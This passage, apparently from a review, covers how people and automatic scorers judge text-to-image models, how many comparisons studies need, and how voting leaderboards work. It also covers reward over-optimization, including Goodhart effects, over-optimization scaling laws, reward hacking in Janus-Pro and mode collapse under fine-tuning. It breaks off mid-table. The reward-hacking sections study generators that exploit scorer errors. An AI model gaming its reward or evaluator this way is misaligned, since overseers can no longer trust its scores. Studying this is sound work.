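A blind study hides the models' names and randomizes which model appears on the left or right. Random placement matters because people can favour one side. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, the public voting site formerly known as LMArena, records a bias towards the left-hand model in comparisons that the site had inserted into ordinary chats. Arena corrected for this bias on four leaderboards, none of which ranks image generators. Hiding the names does not fully blind raters who can recognize a model by its style.

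### Gecko: the same models under different tests

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested how much the prompts and the question put to raters affect the outcome. They collected more than 100,000 human answers about images from four models: Imagen, Muse, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They used two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. Gecko(R) draws on existing datasets and includes prompts of up to 570 characters. For Gecko(S), a language model wrote most of the prompts and people checked them. Each prompt in the set tests a particular skill, such as counting, colour or rendering text.

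All the questions were about prompt alignment, but raters answered them in four formats:

- **Word level:** mark each word of the prompt as matching the image or not.
- **Rating:** score the match from 1 to 5.
- **Yes/no questions:** answer automatically generated questions about the prompt's content.
- **Side by side:** choose which of two images matches the prompt better.

Wiles and colleagues declared a winner only when the difference was significant at p < 0.001. On Gecko(R), the winners were as follows.

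| Pair | Word level | Rating | Yes/no questions | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, Muse | Muse | Neither | Neither | Imagen |
| Imagen, SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | Neither | Imagen |
| Imagen, SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 | Imagen | Imagen |
| Muse, SDXL | Neither | SDXL | Neither | Neither |
| Muse, SD 1.5 | Neither | Muse | Muse | Muse |
| SDXL, SD 1.5 | SDXL | Neither | SDXL | SDXL |

For three of the six pairs, the formats produced opposite winners, each with strong statistical significance. More raters would not have settled these conflicts, because the formats seem to measure somewhat different things. On Gecko(S), by contrast, all four formats agreed on five pairs. For the sixth, three formats favoured Muse over SDXL and the side-by-side format found no difference. The overall winner also depended on the prompts, since SDXL had the highest average ratings on Gecko(R) and Muse had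 the highest on Gecko(S).

Some prompts were hard to judge. A rater may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, and raters can reasonably disagree about what counts as "a futuristic sculpture". When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, all conflicts on Gecko(S) disappeared and Gecko(R) had fewer. But this filtering removes difficult requests that real users make.

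The assessment of automatic metrics also changed. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the word-level scores and its accuracy in predicting the side-by-side choices. PyramidCLIP is a variant of CLIP, and DSG and TIFA are the question-based metrics from the previous section.

| | Gecko(R), word level | Gecko(R), side by side | Gecko(S), word level | Gecko(S), side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
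| DSG | 0.35 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| TIFA | 0.26 | 41.7% | 0.39 | 53.2% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.26 | 64.3% | 0.22 | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 0.14 | 54.4% | 0.25 | 67.2% |

DSG is the best of the four on both prompt sets when judged by word-level scores, but it comes behind both versions of CLIP when judged by side-by-side choices. This is probably because DSG marks each of a few questions as right or wrong, so it often cannot separate two similar images. Wiles and colleagues also introduced their own metric, which did well in every format, although its closest rival, VQAScore, predicted side-by-side choices slightly better on one of the two prompt sets.

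Researchers disagree on which format is the most reliable. Otani and colleagues considered comparisons easier for raters and more consistent than ratings. Wiles and colleagues found the lowest agreement among raters in the side-by-side format, where alpha was below 0.5 for six of the 12 combinations of model pair and prompt set. If two images match a prompt equally well, a forced choice between them is nearly random, but a rater who scores each image can give both the same rating.

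### How many comparisons a study needs

Even a perfectly designed study has sampling error. If people choose the fine-tuned model's image in a fraction w of n independent comparisons, the standard error of w is √(w(1 − w)/n). With 300 pairs and a win rate of 55%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 61%. The interval includes 50%, so the study has not shown that people prefer either model.

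To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate w at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1,220 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 76% | 27 |

The 54% and 76% rows show the win rates predicted from PickScore gaps for two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Thirty pairs would usually be enough to confirm the larger gain if it were real, but confirming the smaller one would take more than a thousand.

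These numbers assume independent comparisons. If three people judge each of 100 pairs, the study has 300 votes, but the second and third votes on a pair partly repeat the first. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of votes per pair and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same pair. For evenly matched models, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, which gives ρ = 0.3 and a design effect of 1.6. The 300 votes are then equivalent to about 188 independent ones, and the interval around 55% widens to 48–62%. If everyone agreed on every pair, the 300 votes would be equivalent to only 100. Extra votes on the same pair help show which pairs people disagree on, but they improve the win-rate estimate less than votes on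 new pairs would.

The same applies to many pairs from one prompt. Suppose a study uses 30 prompts with ten seeds each. A model that handles one prompt well will probably win most of its ten comparisons. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 pairs give only as much information as 107 independent pairs, and the interval runs from 46% to 64%. One person's votes are also correlated, because the same taste affects all of them. With a fixed budget, adding prompts and people is therefore usually better than collecting more votes on the same images.

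Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their ratings of images for 1,000 captions. With few captions, the ranking of the four models often changed by chance. In one place in the paper they say a stable ranking needs more than 100 captions, and in another more than 500. Many of the papers they surveyed had used fewer than 100 images per model. Using few ratings per image also caused errors, and in some small samples Stable Diffusion's images appeared better aligned with the captions than the real photographs.

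### How public voting boards work

Public voting boards collect far more votes than a single paper can. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a prompt, sees the results from two models and votes for the one that better fits their needs. The models' names appear only after the vote.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose people choose model A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. Each gap in strength is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A is then 0.81 ahead of C, which gives a predicted win rate of 69% even if A and C were never compared. Leaderboards rescale the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 35-point lead means a win rate of 55%.

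The calculation gives each model a single score, although models differ in what they do well. In January 2026, Arena ranked Qwen-Image-2512 thirteenth overall but sixth for portraits. The overall rank therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and about 43% of Arena's image prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. Arena also removed about 15% of prompts as noise, such as requests for a written résumé. Strong models then gained points and weak ones lost them, because votes on those prompts had narrowed the gap between their scores.

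*Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a more controlled leaderboard. The company began with an open public vote in 2024 but now uses evaluators it screens in advance. They must look at both images for a minimum time, and they see short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. Each model makes one image per prompt, with the same seed number.

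| | Arena | Artificial Analysis | A paper's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users' own | Curated in English, refreshed monthly | Researchers' choice, often from a benchmark |
| Voters | The prompts' authors | Screened evaluators | Crowd workers, experts or colleagues |
| Usual comparison | Different developers' models | Different developers' models | A fine-tuned model with its base or a competitor |

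Each month, Artificial Analysis flags prompts for removal if the higher-rated model does not win on them clearly more often than chance. This makes the leaderboard better at separating models, but the remaining prompts probably show larger differences between models than a random sample of requests would. Removing prompts on which higher-rated models do not reliably win may also reinforce the existing ranking.

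Even thousands of votes don't settle which of two closely rated models people prefer. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 1,195 points and GPT Image 2.5 Flare had 1,189, each with at least 13,000 votes and a margin of error of ±9 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 6-point gap means that the higher-rated model wins about 51% of the time. FLUX.2 [flex], listed 22nd with 6,114 votes, could have ranked anywhere from 18th to 31st. Artificial Analysis treats all votes as independent and acknowledges that its margins of error may therefore be slightly too narrow.

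Ratings from different dates are not strictly comparable, because the rules for counting votes change. Arena began removing voters with anomalous patterns in September 2025, removed duplicate votes on images in January 2026, and added votes from its agent mode in October 2026. A study can avoid this problem by comparing the fine-tuned and base models at the same time, on the same prompts and with the same raters.

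### A quick choice and a considered judgement

Most people vote after only a brief look. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, workers took a median of 18 seconds to rate an image for both fidelity and alignment. Someone choosing a picture for a book cover would probably view it at full size, check the lettering and the hands, and consider whether it suits the text around it, and they might also want several different ideas. People who vote quickly are likely to favour what they can see at once, and may miss a flaw that makes an image unusable.

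It is hard to find studies that ask the same people to judge the same images both by quick choice and with a task in mind. The nearest is *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), in which annotators imagined a work task and compared sets of images. Agreement between annotators was moderate to substantial, with kappa between 0.41 and 0.62 on three groups of prompts when only the direction of the preference counted. The annotators did not also make quick choices between single images, so the experiment cannot show how often the two judgements differ. Comparing sets does let people notice a loss of variety, which they cannot see when choosing between two single images.

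What people do with an output also provides evidence. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents using file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval as well as votes. Similar records for image models could show whether people keep and use the pictures they vote for, although a user may download a picture only because they ran out of time.

### Whether people agree enough for one standard

Raters agree much more on narrow factual questions than on overall preference. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on only 65% of image pairs, so preference may seem too divided to serve as a standard. Wang and colleagues' annotators, who checked single requirements, agreed with the majority 95% of the time, which amounts to a kappa of roughly 0.8. Wiles and colleagues likewise found more agreement when raters judged single words or answered specific questions than when they chose between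 whole images.

Raters can disagree even on factual questions. In *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), annotators answered yes or no to whether an image matched a text, and their agreement varied across datasets and was lowest on DrawBench. A long prompt can contain a dozen requirements, and raters who can only answer yes or no must decide how many errors are too many. Agreement seems to depend on how specific the question is as much as on whether it concerns fact or taste.

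A win rate is still meaningful when raters' preferences are divided, because it describes the population as a whole. Researchers can estimate it precisely even if individual votes are hard to predict, but it can hide differences between groups. Suppose half the raters choose the fine-tuned model 80% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. The overall win rate is 55%, which describes neither group, and a study that recruited mostly from one group could report a clear win or a clear loss, depending on the group.

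## Why can a score rise when the output gets no better?

A scorer gives an image the score r = u + e, where u is how much people value the image, measured in the same units as r, and e is the scorer's error. Reward fine-tuning raises the average r, but it can do this by raising e without improving the images. How much of the rise comes from u and how much from e depends on how the errors are distributed and how far training moves the model from the base model.

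### Half of a gain can be error

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof that the ideal model p* under the KL objective is the base model reweighted by exp(r/β). Any other model p falls short of p* on that objective by exactly β·KL(p ‖ p*). If the score r is the sum of an image's true quality u and the scorer's error e, then exp(r/β) equals exp(u/β)·exp(e/β). Overrating an image by one point therefore increases its weight by the same factor as a real one-point improvement.

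If u and e follow a joint normal distribution over the base model's images, the result can be calculated exactly. Reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the average score by var(r)/β and the average human value by cov(u, r)/β, and leaves the spread of both unchanged. The share of the measured gain that reaches u is therefore

cov(u, r) / var(r)

Suppose u and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then var(r) is 2 and cov(u, r) is 1, so human value rises by half as much as the score. With β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4 and the average human value by 2. The KL divergence from the base model is the squared rise in score divided by 2·var(r), or 16/4 = 4 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms). Always keeping the highest-scoring of about 150 images from the base model would produce the same divergence.

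The scorer in this example is decent. It ranks two random images from the base model correctly 75% of the time, and its errors average zero over that model's images. Over the trained model's images, its errors average +2, because training has favoured images with positive errors. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an image that leads by 4 points should win 98% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points only 88%.

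A held-out scorer's average rises by 2, the true gain, if its errors are independent of the training scorer's. It rises by 3 if its errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the training scorer's.

With independent normal errors, human value rises whenever the score does, but by less. Halving β to 0.25 doubles both gains, to 8 for the score and 4 for human value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the same ratio in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A decline in human value after an initial improvement requires a different kind of error.

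### Rare but enormous errors

One possible reason is that errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then reach any average score, however high, while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

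Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for large t. The base model then makes an image with an error above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A fine-tuned model that makes such images once in 250 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has an average score at least 4 points higher. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.06 nats, compared with 4 nats for the same rise in the normal example. People would see no improvement, because 249 of every 250 images are as good as before. The KL penalty barely discourages this because it weights the rare images by how often the model makes them.

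Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of u, and u has no upper limit, then average human value grows without limit as β shrinks. To find out which case is realistic, they examined two reward models for text. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

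Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the failures seen so far. They are an even less likely explanation for a scorer such as HPSv2.1, whose score is a cosine similarity and so cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute the declines others have observed to dependence between error and value, meaning that people tend to dislike the outputs with the largest errors.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

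Such dependence arises easily when training moves the generator towards images that were rare in the scorer's training data. In a made-up example, let s be how saturated an image's colours are, with mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's images. People like images more as s rises to 2 and less as it rises further, with u = s − s²/4. Only about 2% of the base model's images have s above 2, so a scorer trained on similar images could easily learn the simpler rule r = s. Its error is s²/4, which is small for ordinary images and large for extreme ones.

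This scorer looks excellent on the base model's images, where r and u have a correlation of 0.94. The reweighting raises both the average saturation and the score by 1/β, while human value changes by 1/β − 1/(4β²). The table compares this with the earlier example.

| β | Independent error: change in score | Independent error: change in value | Growing error: change in score | Growing error: change in value |
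|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | +8 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +10 | +5 | +5 | −1.25 |

At β = 0.25, the scorer with the growing error gives the images 4 points more than the base model's, although people value them no more highly. With a smaller β, the score keeps rising while the images become worse than they were before training.

### Measured curves of over-optimization

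Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

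They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d·(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d·(a − b·log d)

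The gain on the best-of-n curve peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero when d = a/b. Since the divergence is d², the gain reaches zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The made-up saturation example also follows the best-of-n form, with a = √2 and b = ½, though real scorers may fail in more complicated ways.

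Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They think the loss captured by b comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

In one example, the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one later recovered. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

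The same divergence can mean mild optimization with one method and severe over-optimization with another. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both for its gold score to peak and for that score to decline. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

### The gold judge was a model too

These curves show how a small reward model's scores differ from a larger one's, not how they differ from human judgement. Both models came from the same GPT-3 family, and errors they share would raise both scores without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could limit how far the results carry over, and that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want.

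Some evidence from human judges predates their experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimizing a summarizer against a reward model at first produced summaries that people preferred. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less, and eventually they were less likely to choose a summary the higher it scored. This confirms the shape of the curve for one task, though not the exact formulas.

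Most later work still uses a model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge win rates. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate scorer. Over-optimization therefore still occurs without a separate scorer, because the training pairs contain only limited information about what people want.

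Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the value of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the average. The possible gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the tuned model's divergence from the base model. Taken literally, this formula means that a developer who has reached the full gain from 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it. Increasing K beyond about log M adds no further gain and risks over-optimization. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but the gold scores in those experiments came from a reward model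 with 70 billion parameters, not from people.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judge models of various sizes. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once trained writers that reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501.

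The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the result. The gold judge was again a model, trained on Reddit votes, and it matched those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result fits the saturation example, in which accuracy on ordinary outputs does little to predict errors on the outputs that training will produce.

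### Reward hacking in an image generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same problem in images. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image piece by piece much as a language model generates text, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPSv2;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
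- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt;
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

The metrics tracked during training included Aesthetic Score and DeQA, which rate an image's look and technical quality without regard to the prompt.

| Reward | What rose | What fell | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
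| Grounding DINO or ORM | The reward itself | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern reported | Still oversaturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a general vision-language scorer) did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. In the HPSv2 run, the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

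Some faults recurred whichever reward was used. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, objects were fragmented or had overlapping outlines, and in one image a human body had merged with a bear's head. To see why training did not remove these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, one with artifacts and one without. They counted how often each metric scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

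| Metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ORM | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. HPSv2 and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and Aesthetic Score seems to score the flawed images higher. Grounding DINO and ORM gave tied scores to about 70% of the pairs. When an artifact lowers u and leaves r unchanged, e rises by the same amount. Training then does not penalise the artifact, so it will favour a change that raises the score even if that change also brings in the artifact.

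The falling metrics do not prove that the images became worse overall, because each metric has its own errors. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images, training on HPSv2 raised the overall score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.28 to 0.36, and even its realism score rose. For the 7-billion-parameter version, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and the overall score fell from 0.47 to 0.45. Perhaps the weaker model had so much room for improvement that its gains outweighed the artifacts. GPT-4o is a mediocre judge of images, so only human raters could establish whether the images improved.

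### Why training favours a single look

A model can also lose variety even if the scorer makes no errors. The objective scores each image independently and averages the results. If one image scores highest for a prompt, replacing any other image with it raises the average. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proved that without a penalty, the model with the highest average score generates only that image. They conclude that the problem is the objective and that a better scorer would not help.

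The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues. Suppose a base model produces portraits in three looks, equally often, and each look has a fixed PickScore.

| Look | Score | Base model | Ideal model, β = 1 | Ideal model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted | 22.0 | 33% | 25% | 0.2% |
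| Photographic | 22.2 | 33% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Glossy | 22.6 | 33% | 45% | 98% |
| Average score | | 22.27 | 22.33 | 22.59 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.6 means that people choose the glossy portrait over the painted one 65% of the time. They choose the painted one in the other 35% of comparisons, but the model with β = 0.1 almost never produces it. Fine-tuning has turned a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output, even though the scorer predicted the preference perfectly. The earlier normal examples kept their spread only because their scores had no upper limit.

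Training makes the loss of variety hard to reverse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that once a look has become rare, the training groups no longer contain examples of it, so neither the reward nor the penalty can bring it back. In their experiments, the generated images covered a steadily smaller region throughout training.

### Measuring variety

The usual way to measure variety is to generate several images for one prompt and average the distances between them. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) does this with LPIPS and DreamSim, two neural measures of how different two images look. It distinguishes loss of variety from semantic collapse, in which the images no longer show recognizable content.

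Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts with a separate measure for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces:** the average similarity between the faces in different portraits.
- **Style:** how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images come close to, relative to what other real paintings achieve.
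- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap across images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** how widely saturation, brightness and contrast vary.

FLUX was trained using HPSv2.1 as the reward, separately with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The table also includes GenEval, which checks whether images show the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions.

| | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
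|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training scorer) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| PickScore, unscaled | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

The score from the training scorer rose by 16% to 18%, while PickScore barely changed and every measure of variety got worse. Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage. Some of this lost variety is a failure to follow instructions, because the prompts for style and tone explicitly ask for different styles and lighting. The exact sizes of these changes also deserve some caution, since Chen and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own and took Flow-GRPO's settings from a run that used PickScore.

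Automatic measures of variety also need checking against human judgement, and people need guidance to judge variety well. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed experts two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. With four images in each set, the experts gave the expected answer only 30% of the time, no better than chance. When the question named an attribute, such as the colour of the apples, they were right 82.5% of the time. With eight images per set, they were right 53.3% of the time when the attribute was named, and 77.9% when they were also asked to count the different types first. The Vendi Score, a common measure that estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, matched human judgements about 65% of the time at best, and 80% when the two models differed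 more.

### What a rater sees

Most human studies of image generators show one image from each model for each prompt, so their win rates, like the training objective, don't account for variety. In the portrait example, a model that always made the glossy portrait would win about 58% of comparisons with the base model, even if every portrait were identical. That figure would correctly measure which single image people prefer. Raters may not notice that the look stays the same, because the subject changes with each prompt.

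Chen and colleagues showed 20 people 80 sets of images from five models and asked which model best delivered the requested variety without repeating itself. For tone, people chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%. Jena and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL six times for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, before and after training it on PickScore. The trained model's pictures scored highly but no longer varied in pose and background, a loss that nobody could detect from a single picture.

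## Do people prefer the images of models fine-tuned on a reward?

People often prefer a fine-tuned model's images, but a higher reward score does not guarantee that they will. In early studies of Stable Diffusion, people chose the fine-tuned model over its base model in roughly 60% to 70% of comparisons. In a 2025 study of FLUX, four fine-tuning methods raised the average score on the reward used in training, but none raised the share of images that raters considered excellent overall.

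### Early gains on Stable Diffusion

When Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL in 2023, they used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageReward. They also tried three less direct ways of using the same scorer on the same base model:

- **Dataset filtering** labels poor training images as "Weird image", so that the model learns to keep them apart from good ones.
- **Reward weighting** gives higher-scoring images more influence on the training.
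- **RAFT** generates images, trains the model on the highest-scoring ones and then repeats the process.

Raters ranked the results for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult prompts. The table gives each method's human win rate over the base model.

| Method | Real users' prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
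| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

If each prompt is treated as an independent comparison, the 95% interval for ReFL's win rate is 54% to 63% on the real users' prompts, so the gain is probably real. On the difficult prompts, the interval is 48% to 69%, which includes an even split. The raters may not have been independent of the project, because the procedure followed that of an earlier comparison in which the researchers ranked the images themselves.

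With the same scorer and base model, win rates ranged from 21% to 59%, depending on the method and the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting and to the limited quality of the generated images it trains on. The win rates alone do not show whether the ImageReward score kept rising as people came to like the images less.

To test Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on the pairs in Pick-a-Pic and had crowd workers compare the fine-tuned model's images with the base model's. A majority vote of five workers decided each comparison. The fine-tuned model won about 70% of comparisons on PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 test prompts, and about 65% on the prompts of HPSv2's benchmark. If workers had split in the same proportion on every prompt, a 70% win rate by majority would correspond to only 61% of individual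 votes, close to ReFL's result.

### Using a scorer to choose examples

A scorer can also select training images instead of serving as the reward. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Diffusion-DRO, which used HPSv2 to score about a million images from Pick-a-Pic and kept the top 500 as examples. Training moves Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards these examples and away from the images the model currently generates. Because training never maximizes HPSv2 directly, it is less likely to push the model towards new images that HPSv2 overrates.

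The human study compared Diffusion-DRO with the base model, Diffusion-DPO, and Diffusion-KTO, a related method that learns from images marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO had an advantage because they began from a model already fine-tuned on the same 500 examples. Each comparison used a sample of 60 prompts, with 35 responses per prompt collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers chose the image they preferred, and the majority decided the winner for each prompt. The table shows how often Diffusion-DRO won according to each scorer on the full set of 3,200 prompts, and how often it won according to people.

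| Opponent | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90% | 88% | 83% | 47% | 75% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 64% | 59% | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 71% | 63% | 56% | 65% | 67% |

People also preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model, but by a smaller margin than three of the four scorers indicated. Wu, Ruan and colleagues cite the average of the four scorers, which is close to the human result against Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and the base model. Against the base model, however, the average is 77% only because CLIPScore's 47% offsets three much higher figures, so the agreement there may be partly luck.

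With 60 prompts, the interval for the 75% win rate is 64% to 86%. The result against Diffusion-DPO, 34 prompts out of 60, has an interval of 44% to 69%, which does not establish a winner. Majority voting with 35 votes per prompt also enlarges the gap, even more than it did for Diffusion-DPO. If the workers' votes split in the same proportion on every prompt, a model could win 75% of the prompts with 56% of individual votes. The true share is probably higher, because some prompts have a clearer winner than others.

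Fine-tuning raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these prompts by 0.90, from 20.92 to 21.82. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gain predicts that a single person would choose the fine-tuned model's image 71% of the time. The human result is compatible with this prediction, but also with a much smaller preference, because the study counts the prompts each model won rather than individual votes.

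Developers can also skip training and use a scorer to pick the best of several finished images. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Baiqi Li, Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared scorers used this way on images from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. Each scorer chose from three to nine images per prompt, and people rated how well the chosen image matched the prompt. Choosing with VQAScore, a question-based metric, raised the ratings two to three times as much as choosing with PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward.

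The researchers had helped to develop VQAScore, and people rated the images on prompt alignment, which VQAScore is designed to measure. PickScore might well have done better if they had judged overall appeal. Choosing the best of nine images is also mild optimization, at about 1.3 nats from the base model, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a model were trained on VQAScore for thousands of steps.

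### FLUX scored higher without impressing raters

The largest comparison involving DanceGRPO gave a much less favourable result. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with five methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the scorer. The three existing methods were ReFL, DanceGRPO and a version of DRaFT. They also introduced Direct-Align, which passes the scorer's gradient back to earlier generation steps, and SRPO, which combines Direct-Align with a different reward. SRPO scores the same image twice, once with a desired quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with an undesired one, and trains on the difference.

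Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human study, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators per prompt. They graded images as excellent, good, pass or fail. The last three columns give the share of images graded excellent.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
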